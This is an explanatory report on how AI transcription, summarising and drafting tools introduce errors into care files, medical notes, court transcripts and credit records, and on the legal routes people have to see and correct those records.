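# Correcting AI-introduced errors in administrative records that the people affected cannot see

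## Administrative records, AI drafting and what the person can see

An administrative record is information about an identifiable person that an organisation keeps to make or support decisions about them. Councils, hospitals, courts, police forces and credit bureaus all keep them. The organisation that holds a record and is responsible for its accuracy is the record-keeper; European law uses the term "controller". Many record-keepers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe, summarise or draft what goes into a file, and the software sometimes adds false information or leaves out things that matter. The person in the file is often best placed to notice these errors, because they know what they said at the meeting or whether they paid the bill. But often they cannot see the record, or they can see the entry but cannot get the recording or form that would prove it wrong.

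### Records and the people who act on them

A care file holds the visit notes, referrals from schools or doctors, assessments and meeting minutes that a social services department has gathered about a child or adult it supports. It may cover a whole childhood. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described the file as the record of somebody's life, which adults later ask to read.

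A medical note is a clinician's account of one consultation, with the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and, in the United States, the codes that determine the bill. A credit file lists a person's loans, card balances and missed payments. The credit bureau compiles this information secondhand from lenders, debt collectors and other bodies, known in the trade as furnishers. A police intelligence entry can rest on much less evidence, sometimes only an informant's claim to have seen a man with gang members.

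People who have never met the person act on all of these records. Imagine a social worker's note that a mother has talked about suicide. A manager reads the note and orders a fuller assessment, which repeats the sentence, perhaps without the date or the circumstances. A lawyer copies it into a chronology for the family court, and a judge has to decide whether it helps to justify taking the child into care. By the time the mother hears the sentence in court, several professionals have relied on it, but only the social worker was at the original meeting. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* that Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the British legal charity JUSTICE, uses a similar note to explain what is at stake.

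Drawing on seventeen years in British policing, safeguarding and related work, Karl Hopkins writes in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it without going back to the underlying material. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but it fits how case systems work. For instance, Russell Webster describes how probation officers in England and Wales can search their case management system for old notes that resemble a query in meaning, even if the wording differs. This makes old entries easier to find, whether or not they were correct.

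A record's source material is the recording, form, document or earlier entry it was made from. An AI-introduced error is a false, missing or misleading entry that comes from an AI tool and not from the source material. If the mother did talk about suicide and the tool reported it, there is no AI-introduced error, even if she was exaggerating. If a clerk typed the wrong date of birth in 2009 and a summarising tool repeats it, the mistake is the clerk's. The definition includes "misleading" because a summary can be wrong without containing a false fact. Hopkins gives the example of a draft that smooths over a person's hesitation and turns real uncertainty into confident official prose.

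### Where AI writes to records

Most rules for AI in government concern the end of the process, where a system recommends an outcome or produces a risk score. AI now does much of its work earlier, in transcribing, summarising, drafting, coding into fields, matching and scoring. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a public list of its projects, describes examples of each in the British justice system.

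Transcription turns recorded speech into text. Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals in immigration cases, use a tool called Judicial Transcribe to make written records of evidence and argument. Summarising shortens a conversation to the parts that the software selects. A sister product, Justice Transcribe, does this for meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. Drafting tools compose documents that nobody dictated. *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (Techdirt, 2025) is about a product from the American company Axon that writes police reports from the sound recorded by officers' body-worn cameras. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists several of the British government's own projects, including a tool for hospital discharge summaries.

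One product often does all of this, and buyers tend to call the whole bundle "transcription". Morgan compared Magic Notes, the tool in use in Dumfries and Galloway, to a Dictaphone with a typist. The comparison fits a word-for-word transcript better than a summary, since a typist does not choose what to leave out. In the same CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, defined the tools more broadly as ones that frontline workers use to automatically generate official documents from a recorded conversation. They run on foundation models, which are large models trained on enormous amounts of data, like those behind ChatGPT.

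Coding into fields means converting free text or raw data into fixed categories, such as a diagnosis code or a ticked box. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes how the tools that English councils are piloting put care assessments into standardised templates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* reports that some products create documents already formatted for public bodies' systems. In a pilot at the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates misuse of powers of attorney, software sorts bank transactions into groups before an investigator reviews them. A wrong category is easy to overlook because it is a single word or number, without a surrounding sentence that might make a reader doubt it.

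Matching links data to a person. When someone on probation checks in online, software compares their video with the photograph on file and recommends whether to accept the match, and a probation practitioner confirms it. The ministry also compares location data from the GPS tags of people on probation for theft and similar offences with the places where police have recorded crimes. A matching mistake can put an accurate entry in the wrong person's file.

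Scoring produces a number or level from data already held. Since 2019, staff in every prison in England and Wales have had access to an estimate, calculated by software from a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody, of how many violent incidents the prisoner may be involved in over the next year. Such a score is an inference, an entry that a person or software concluded from other data without observing it. Any errors in the older entries carry over into the score. It is also harder to show that a score is false than that a date of birth is, since a year without fights does not prove the estimate was mistaken.

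In nearly all of these services, a staff member is supposed to check the output, but how thoroughly they check varies. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute they spent anywhere from a few minutes to several hours reviewing what the tool had written, and that some had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts.

### How widely public services use these tools

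The largest count comes from probation. According to the Ministry of Justice, by 14 September 2026 Justice Transcribe was available to more than 12,000 probation officers and had summarised over 1.5 million meetings in a little over eleven months. The total was 1.2 million at the end of July, so roughly 300,000 summaries date from the last seven weeks of that period. The count comes from the tool's usage logs, according to the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), and covers only meetings in which an officer used the tool. It does not measure what share of all probation meetings were summarised or how many summaries officers corrected before filing.

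Parker writes that 85 local authorities were using one particular AI transcription tool in social work in 2025. That count probably overstates how much their staff use it. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff but had about 300 regular users nine or ten months into its rollout, because Morgan made the training compulsory and let each worker decide whether to use the tool. The same caution applies to a figure for general practice from CARE, a British Christian charity, which counts the 98% of GPs who have access to AI transcription through a single platform, not those who use it.

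In early 2026, 28% of physicians answering the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The share who reported using it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%. Police use looks more scattered. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) refers to a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use AI for this purpose.

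AI drafting is attractive mainly because it saves time. A pilot in Swindon cut social workers' administrative time by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), which announced the first English guidance on AI to cover both children's and adult social care. Four in five care providers keep digital records, so most of the files that AI tools could write to already exist.

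### Five ways a record can be out of sight

The person may not know that the record exists. When an officer links a man to a gang in an intelligence database, the man gets no letter about it and has no particular reason to suspect it.

Some people can read their records only if they ask for them. A woman who grew up in care, for example, can apply for her file at thirty, long after its entries helped decide where she lived at eight.

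Sometimes the person sees a decision but not the entry behind it. For example, a lender might refuse someone a loan because of a missed payment recorded in a credit file they have never opened, and they may well blame their income instead.

A person who can read the entry may still lack the source material that would expose the error. For example, a parent may read in a social worker's report that she spoke of suicide, deny it, and find that the recording no longer exists. Lefley warns in Hilborne's article that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, which leaves a court without the best evidence of who is right. Without the recording, a parent who did speak of suicide can also safely deny it. Home visits usually weren't recorded before these tools arrived either, but the social worker had chosen the words of the note and could answer questions about them. A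 social worker who approved an AI draft weeks ago may not know whether a phrase came from the client or from the software. The draft may also be gone. Staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote in Techdirt that the group's investigation had concluded that Draft One seems deliberately designed to avoid audits.

Finally, the law may allow an agency to withhold the record. Police can refuse to show a suspect an intelligence entry if it would reveal the informant. In European Union countries, the person may then be able to ask a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data protection law, to check the record on their behalf. This is called indirect access, and the person may learn little more than that a check took place.

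One record can be hidden in several of these ways, so a person who gets past one obstacle may face another. The woman who obtains her care file may find an entry she is sure is wrong but no record of the conversation it was based on.

### The law on seeing and correcting records

Three bodies of law matter most for correction, and all three predate record-keepers' use of generative AI. US credit-reporting law, chiefly the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, lets consumers obtain their credit file and lodge a dispute, a formal challenge that obliges the record-keeper to investigate an entry. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people make an access request for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. They can also seek rectification under Article 16, which means having inaccurate personal data corrected or completed. The United Kingdom keeps its own version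 of the GDPR. US privacy and health-records law, mainly the Privacy Act of 1974 for federal agencies and the HIPAA rules for most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, provides for a similar correction called amendment. A person whose request for amendment is refused can have a statement of disagreement attached to the entry.

### Contestability as oversight

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge an entry or decision and have it reconsidered. A right to object to a file is of little use to someone who does not know about it.

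Fairness is one reason to let people contest records about them. Proposals for the oversight of AI also include contestability, reasoning that affected people can catch errors the record-keeper would miss. No manager can review 1.5 million probation meetings, but each person supervised was present at their own. They also have a strong motive to object to false entries, and they are independent of both the software and the employer. The record-keeper's own figures may be of little help because, as Hopkins points out, a careful officer's corrections to a bad draft usually leave no trace. The organisation therefore cannot easily tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one that its staff keep correcting. For this reason, Hopkins wants public bodies to ask of any AI drafting tool whether the person affected could contest the result, and to keep the source material and original draft as evidence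 for a challenge.

The reasoning depends on the person being able to see enough of the record to object. It also assumes that undisputed errors are similar to disputed ones, which is doubtful if mistakes last longest in the records that are hardest to see. The alternative is a random audit, which does not require a complaint. The record-keeper or an outside body selects records at random and compares them with their source material.

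## How AI puts errors into records, and how often

Most note-taking tools work in two stages. Speech recognition software turns a conversation into text and guesses who said what (diarisation). A language model then turns the transcript into a note, letter or assessment, which involves deciding what to leave out. Either stage can introduce errors, and a mistake in the transcript usually carries over into the note. Some workers skip the recording and type or paste their own notes into a chatbot, which involves only the second stage.

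### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is fabrication, a statement with no basis in the source material. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test in which 20 medical note-taking systems, or "AI scribes", wrote up simulated consultations. Some of the notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed this. The phrase probably appeared because language models generate text by predicting likely next words, and such phrases are common in real medical notes. A doctor who later reads the note may assume that a colleague has already checked for a lump.

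A substitution replaces the right fact with a wrong one. In the same test, notes from 12 of the 20 systems named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The audit does not trace these mistakes to either stage, though speech recognition could easily confuse drug names that sound alike.

Seventeen of the systems left out important details about the patients' mental health that had come up in the recordings. Omissions like these are harder to catch than a wrong drug, which a reader can see and question, because every sentence in the note can be true.

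Transcripts can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. In July 2026 the Court of Appeals of Indiana complained about the trial transcript in a drug case, *Williams v. State*. The court's footnote, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), lists several errors, including crediting the trial judge with the prosecution's closing argument and the bailiff with an objection presumably from the defendant's side. A related error is naming the wrong people. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order naming plaintiffs who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, according to a news report reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025).

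A summary can include a true fact but change its meaning. The clearest example is in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria. A father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, and a report to a children's court listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that the parents had provided. The child did have the doll, but the report presented a sign of danger as a sign of good parenting.

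An unsupported inference is a conclusion that the material does not justify. Reviewers in Victoria suspected that ChatGPT had helped to write another document, which praised a woman's "genuine care and unwavering dedication" to a child. A social worker might reach that view after months of visits, but software given a page of typed notes has no basis for it. The claim is also hard to disprove, because no recording or form could show that somebody lacks dedication.

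Finally, AI can copy an existing error into new records. Suppose the note with the invented "no masses found" goes into the patient's file, and a second tool accurately summarises the file for a specialist. The finding now appears in two documents with different dates and authors, and the specialist may well take this as confirmation.

### How these errors differ from clerical slips

Clerks, doctors and social workers also make mistakes in records, but theirs tend to be easy to recognize, such as two swapped digits, a misspelled surname or an empty box. A language model writes an invented finding in the same confident prose as a true one, and OVIC warns that users may overlook mistakes for this reason.

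AI errors also recur. Clerks differ in the mistakes they make, but a weakness in one product affects every office that uses it. Six of the Ontario systems left out mental-health details in both consultations, which suggests a recurring weakness rather than chance. Even a low error rate produces many errors when a tool is widely used. At a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred, 15,000 of the 1.5 million probation summaries made with Justice Transcribe would contain a serious error.

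Changing vendors may not help much. The 12 Ontario systems that got a drug wrong came from 12 different vendors, and all worked from the same two recordings.

The other difference is that a record-keeper may be unable to tell where a phrase came from without the recording, the prompt and the first draft. In the Victorian case, only the worker's own ChatGPT account showed what the worker had typed and what ChatGPT had replied. The department's logs showed only that staff had visited the website. The worker then resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

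### The Ontario test

The Ontario figures come from a purchasing exercise. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, was drawing up a list of AI scribes that doctors and hospitals could buy. It sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a consultation, and the bidders sent back the notes their systems produced. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved vendors and found that each vendor's notes contained at least one kind of inaccuracy.

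These results are shares of systems. A system counts as having fabricated something whether it did so in one note or both, so "9 of 20 systems" does not mean that 45% of notes contained a fabrication. The audit does not report the number of notes with errors, but if each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 9 and 18 of them contained a fabrication. For mental health, six systems fell short in both tests and another 11 in one, which makes exactly 23 notes.

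| Error | Systems, out of 20 | Notes this implies, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 | 9 to 18 (23–45%) |
| A different drug recorded | 12 | 12 to 24 (30–60%) |
| Mental-health details missing | 17 in at least one test, of which 6 in both | 23 (58%) |

Even the low ends of these ranges are high for documents that doctors use to treat people. However, they are not a reliable estimate for a doctor's office in Toronto today. Two recordings are a very small sample, and whoever scripted them may have made them difficult on purpose. No doctor had corrected the notes. The test also predates April 2025, when the list of approved vendors took effect, and language models have improved a great deal since then. But the vendors produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited them, but the auditors point out that nobody could stop a vendor from running a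 recording several times and sending in the best result. If any did, the figures understate how often the software makes errors.

The test didn't include notes that doctors had written themselves, so it can't show whether AI scribes make records worse overall. Doctors typing from memory at the end of the day leave things out too. To learn how many errors end up in patients' files, researchers would need to check the notes that doctors finally saved against recordings of the real consultations and count the mistakes in each note.

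The scoring system helps to explain how these products won approval. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points out of 530, or about 4%, while having a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a system could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. Doctors could therefore learn very little from a system's approval about whether its notes would be right. Hospitals and doctors may also buy scribes that are not on the approved list.

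### Errors in court transcripts

Some of the few public descriptions of such errors by independent readers come from courts. Appeal judges weren't at the trial and depend on the transcript, so they read it closely.

The defendant in the Indiana case received a 40-year sentence after selling drugs to a man who overdosed and died, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. Besides the mixed-up speakers, the appeal court found wrong names for witnesses and lawyers and many typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) reports that the court thought it could still review the case despite the errors, but told people who use such systems that they must proofread the results.

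The court reporter had not admitted to using AI. The judges inferred it from the types of error and wrote only that generative AI "may have assisted". According to Language Log, software was involved, but it was almost certainly an ordinary speech-to-text system whose draft the court reporter had failed to correct. One of the blog's readers replied that many speech recognisers now rely on the same technology as chatbots, so the two are not clearly distinct.

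What happens to the garbled text next matters more than the label. In a raw transcript, readers can see from a nonsensical sentence that something has gone wrong. A language model asked to summarise the same passage would probably produce a clear sentence with the wrong meaning, and an appeal judge would have had no sign of the error.

A day after the Indiana decision, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, raised a similar concern in *Scott v. Collier*. According to TXID News' *AI Errors Infiltrate Federal Court Transcripts*, the court reminded the court reporter that it relies on transcripts being "true and accurate representations of the transcribed proceedings" and imposed no penalty. TXID News, an opinion site with an interest in bitcoin, also describes particular errors from that transcript but gives no page references. The Indiana footnote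 is much better evidence of what these mistakes look like because it cites volume, page and line.

Neither decision shows how common these errors are. In December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare the transcripts of depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. Lawyers are likely to use AI more as a result, according to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026), which would mean more transcripts to check.

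### The Victorian child-protection case

The Victorian case is unusual because a regulator reconstructed nearly every step. In 2023 the state's child protection service learned that the parents of a young child were facing charges for sexual offences, none against the child. It investigated within days and applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. To decide on long-term arrangements, the court needed a Protection Application Report, in which a child protection worker sets out the risks to the child, the family's strengths and a recommendation.

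A worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report. One passage described how the father had used a doll. A later passage treated the same doll as a notable strength, on the grounds that the parents had supported the child's development by supplying age-appropriate toys. The report also called the parents' behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited them with care and support. Some of the spelling was American, and some sentences made no sense. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and it went to the court.

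A department lawyer read the report about a week later, on the day of another hearing. The lawyer found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, suspected that ChatGPT had been used, and alerted the child protection office. In an interview with the department, the worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering any personal information. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement, and notified the people affected and OVIC. Neither the department nor the court changed its decisions about the child.

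OVIC did not accept the worker's denial. Colleagues recalled the worker demonstrating ChatGPT with clients' names, and the passages that looked machine-written contained many names. OVIC thought it unlikely that someone trying to save time would have removed every name before using ChatGPT and put them back afterwards. It found that the department had seriously breached its duties to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

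The department's senior staff also reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year, to see whether this had happened before. In 100 of them, they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. They looked for signs such as American spelling, unusual legal terms and excessively positive descriptions of parents.

That is about one case in eight, but it is a count of suspicious writing. It doesn't show how many documents ChatGPT helped to write or how many contained errors. The reviewers told OVIC that they often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from software or from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. They would have missed any ChatGPT text that read like ordinary casework. One of the documents they flagged described a family home with empty pizza boxes, a musty smell and mildew creeping up the bathroom walls. Nobody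 can tell from the text whether the worker saw all this or typed "messy house" and the software supplied the rest, and a parent who remembers a clean bathroom would have trouble proving it.

The reviewers did not think any of the other documents had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the doll report. OVIC read a sample of nine and agreed.

### Why sign-off misses errors

Two people checked the doll report before the lawyer saw it. The worker claimed to read through ChatGPT's text and adjust it so that it was relevant and made sense, and the manager reviewed the finished report. The report contradicted itself, so either of them could have found the mistake by reading it carefully from beginning to end, without a recording or another home visit.

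The lawyer caught the mistake about the doll partly because the report's style was strange. That clue is disappearing, because current models can write in whatever style a product's designers specify, and the tools that councils buy already produce documents in official formats. If the report had read like a normal social work assessment, the mistake might well have stayed in the file.

Managers were not at the meeting, so they can check only whether a note is consistent and sounds like competent casework, and language models are good at producing text that sounds competent. The worker who was there can do better by comparing the note with their memory, but memory fades. A full check means listening to the recording, which takes an hour for an hour-long visit. Checking therefore reduces the time the tool was bought to save, and a worker who checks everything may save none.

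The best evidence on how staff deal with this is the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of February 2026. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI transcription tools, from 17 local authorities, and senior staff who had bought or evaluated the tools. The authorities were in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on their rights to social care. Interviews can show what goes wrong and how people respond, but they can't produce an error rate, and staff could describe only the errors they had noticed.

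The social workers generally accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but researchers at Parker's institute found wide disagreement among them about how reliable the tools were and what it meant to have a "human in the loop" (a person who checks the output). Someone who thinks of the tool as a typist will look for spelling mistakes, while someone who has seen it invent a suicidal remark will read every line. Parker warns that the consequences could be serious if staff don't review the outputs properly.

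Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) reports that the institute described councils' evaluation and governance of the tools as "limited and light-touch". The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* says the researchers warned that workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in AI-generated notes while having to manage the risks on their own. The threat of blame might make some workers check more carefully, but it doesn't give them time to do so, and it gives them a reason to keep quiet about errors they discover after filing.

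Senior officials can miss AI errors too. In 2025 two American federal judges, Wingate and Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew opinions that cited cases which did not exist. An intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and the judges had not noticed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). More than a year later, on 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out an injunction that Wingate had granted in the Mississippi case and ordered the case reassigned, according to Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (2026). Lawyers on both sides have good reason to check the citations in a public court opinion, but nobody in that position reads a social worker's note about a home visit.

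OntarioMD had advised doctors to review their AI-written notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario wants vendors to add this step. It would remind hurried doctors to look, but it would prove only that they had clicked a button. The manager in Victoria had done the equivalent by signing the doll report.

The public cases don't show that sign-off is useless, because they are the ones in which it failed. Successful corrections usually leave no trace, as Hopkins observed, so the share of errors that staff catch could be high or low. That share probably depends on the kind of error. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study had caught invented reports of suicidal thoughts, which would alarm anyone who had been in the room. A remark that the tool left out, or a description slightly kinder or harsher than the conversation justified,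 is much easier to miss. The errors that remain after review are therefore likely to be the subtler ones, and the client may be the only person who would recognise them.

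## Finding out that a record exists and obtaining a copy

Clients cannot recognise a wrong entry until they read it, and they seldom look for records about themselves without a reason. They first have to learn that the record exists and work out which organisation holds it, then ask for a copy and judge whether the reply is complete.

### What prompts people to look

When a US lender turns down an applicant because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the name and contact details of the credit bureau that supplied the report, and explain that the applicant can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it. The notice is unusually useful because it arrives when the applicant has a reason to care about the report. It need not identify the entry that counted against them, but a separate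 law entitles applicants to the lender's main reasons, such as a late payment.

European law relies more on privacy notices. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation must explain what it does with people's data, including data it got from somebody else. These notices are general, so a parent could read all of a council's notice without learning that a social worker had written anything about suicide. Many people never open them. Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, moved 275,000 accounts to a subsidiary, choosing them by customers' age and familiarity with online channels. It put the privacy notice in its app and online accounts without alerting customers, and several of the people who complained had never seen it, according to Jarbekk and Axelsson in the law firm newsletter *Privacy Corner*. The Italian regulator fined the bank nearly €18 million.

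A decision letter can be more helpful if it refers to the document behind the decision. A woman who learns that the council has refused her home care "following the assessment of 3 March" knows to ask for that assessment. If the letter gives only the outcome, she may not think to ask for any record.

Online portals show people the entry itself. Many patients can read their test results and often their doctors' notes this way. But a portal normally shows the note the doctor signed, without the recording or the first draft.

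These prompts generally don't have to disclose that AI wrote an entry. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making, but this covers only decisions that software makes on its own, not a care note that a social worker has approved. People may guess that a tool was involved if the worker asked to record the meeting, but they have no such clue if the worker typed notes into a chatbot, as in the Victorian child-protection case. Since January 2026, however, California law has required police officers who use AI to write a report to disclose this in the report.

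Even people who can easily see their records often don't look. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated in 2012 that about 44 million Americans a year obtained a copy of their credit file, out of more than 200 million who had one. Free weekly reports and credit apps have probably raised that share since. A larger share of people use medical portals. The US health department's technology office found that in 2022 about three in five Americans were offered online access to their medical records and used it, but this includes people who logged in once for a test result and never opened a doctor's note. Far fewer people probably read their care files than their credit or medical records, because nothing alerts them to a new entry and they usually have to request a copy in writing.

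### Asking for a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR governs access requests, and the UK GDPR works in much the same way. The request should go to the organisation that keeps the record, such as the council for a social worker's note, not to the company that sold it the software. It is harder to know where to send a request for a score, because the organisation that turns somebody down may have bought the score from another company.

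Article 15 begins by giving people the right to have an organisation confirm whether it holds any data about them. They can therefore use an access request to discover a record as well as to read it, but only if they already suspect something.

A request can be a short email. It needs no form, legal language or stated reason, but it helps to be specific. Besides the entry itself, the person can ask where the organisation got any data they didn't supply, and who has received their data. The list of recipients is especially useful for an AI-written note because it shows which other files may now contain the error. It may also name the transcription company, since the GDPR's definition of recipients includes contractors.

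The recording also counts as personal data because it contains the person's voice and words, and a first draft about them counts too. However, the organisation only has to hand over what it still has.

The organisation must normally reply to a request within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the delay within the first month. Some AI transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, as Lefley warned, so a recording that exists when the request arrives may be gone before anyone looks for it. A person who expects a disagreement should therefore ask the organisation at once to keep the recording. Article 18 of the GDPR lets someone who needs data for a legal claim ask an organisation to keep it after the organisation no longer needs it.

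An organisation can't always satisfy a request by pointing to a portal. Jarbekk and Axelsson describe a man who asked a console gaming platform for his transaction history and other information. The company directed him to his user account, which showed the transactions. The Austrian data protection authority decided that a company can lawfully answer with a portal only if the portal covers everything in Article 15. This one left out the recipients, the sources of the data and how long the company would keep it, among other things, so the authority gave the company four weeks to send a full reply. By the same reasoning, a European hospital does not fully answer a patient's request by referring them to a portal that shows only the finished notes.

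### When an organisation can refuse

An organisation can withhold data if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, but it shouldn't refuse the whole request for that reason. If a council's care file names a neighbour who reported a concern, for example, the council would usually have to black out the neighbour's details and send the rest. National laws add further exemptions, such as those for police intelligence.

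The organisation can also refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether this could apply to a first request. A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he systematically subscribed to companies' newsletters, made access requests and then claimed compensation. He replied that his request was legitimate and claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal.

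The judges held that an organisation can refuse even a first request if it demonstrates that the person made it to manufacture a compensation claim, not to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, lists relevant circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, how soon the request followed, and whether they had made many similar requests and claims. People can receive compensation for a wrongful refusal, but must show that it harmed them.

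The ruling should not be a problem for somebody who wants their care file. A mother under investigation did not give the council her data in order to sue it, and checking that an entry is correct is one of the purposes of the right of access. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the court's threshold will be difficult to meet in practice. Jarbekk and Axelsson add that most organisations have no evidence about a person's requests to other organisations. A request is also not abusive merely because the person might use the data in court. The gaming company had suggested that its user really wanted evidence for a civil claim, but the Austrian authority did not accept that as a reason to refuse.

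### The EU proposal to narrow access

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making requests easier to refuse, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. An organisation could refuse or charge for a request if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would still have to prove the abuse, but only to a "reasonable level", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary calls the practical effect speculative, because the test of "manifestly unfounded or excessive" would remain. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warns that organisations could refuse or delay a request on the ground that it does not exclusively concern data protection.

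People often have more than one reason to want a record. The mother may want the recording both to correct her file and to defend herself in the family court. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined this problem for the European Trade Union Institute by applying the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information on how the platform's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and its competitor Ola in a similar case, to disclose some of this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that, under the proposal, an employer could object that a worker was gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The study can only predict how companies and courts would behave. Judges might well read the new wording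 narrowly, but even a weak ground for refusal can defeat someone who has no lawyer.

The proposal is not yet law. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can begin only after that. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy proposed by members of the Parliament. EU leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026, which is no longer realistic. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) covers the Council's position on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. It doesn't mention access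 requests, so it remains unclear whether the narrower rule will survive. Until a new law takes effect, people can use Article 15 as it stands.

### Explanations of scores

A copy of a score isn't much use without an explanation of how it was produced. For automated decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on this phrase arose from a phone contract for €10 a month.

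An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a woman known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the firm had already told CK enough. CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

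The information CK had already received was probably wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it showed that she had very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. She had reason to distrust the information because she knew about the refusal. Someone who had asked out of curiosity would have read the same reply and concluded that nothing was wrong.

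The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the judges suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation could be very good at exposing errors. If a firm tells someone that they would have passed with a different address, and the address on file is one they left years ago, they know what to correct.

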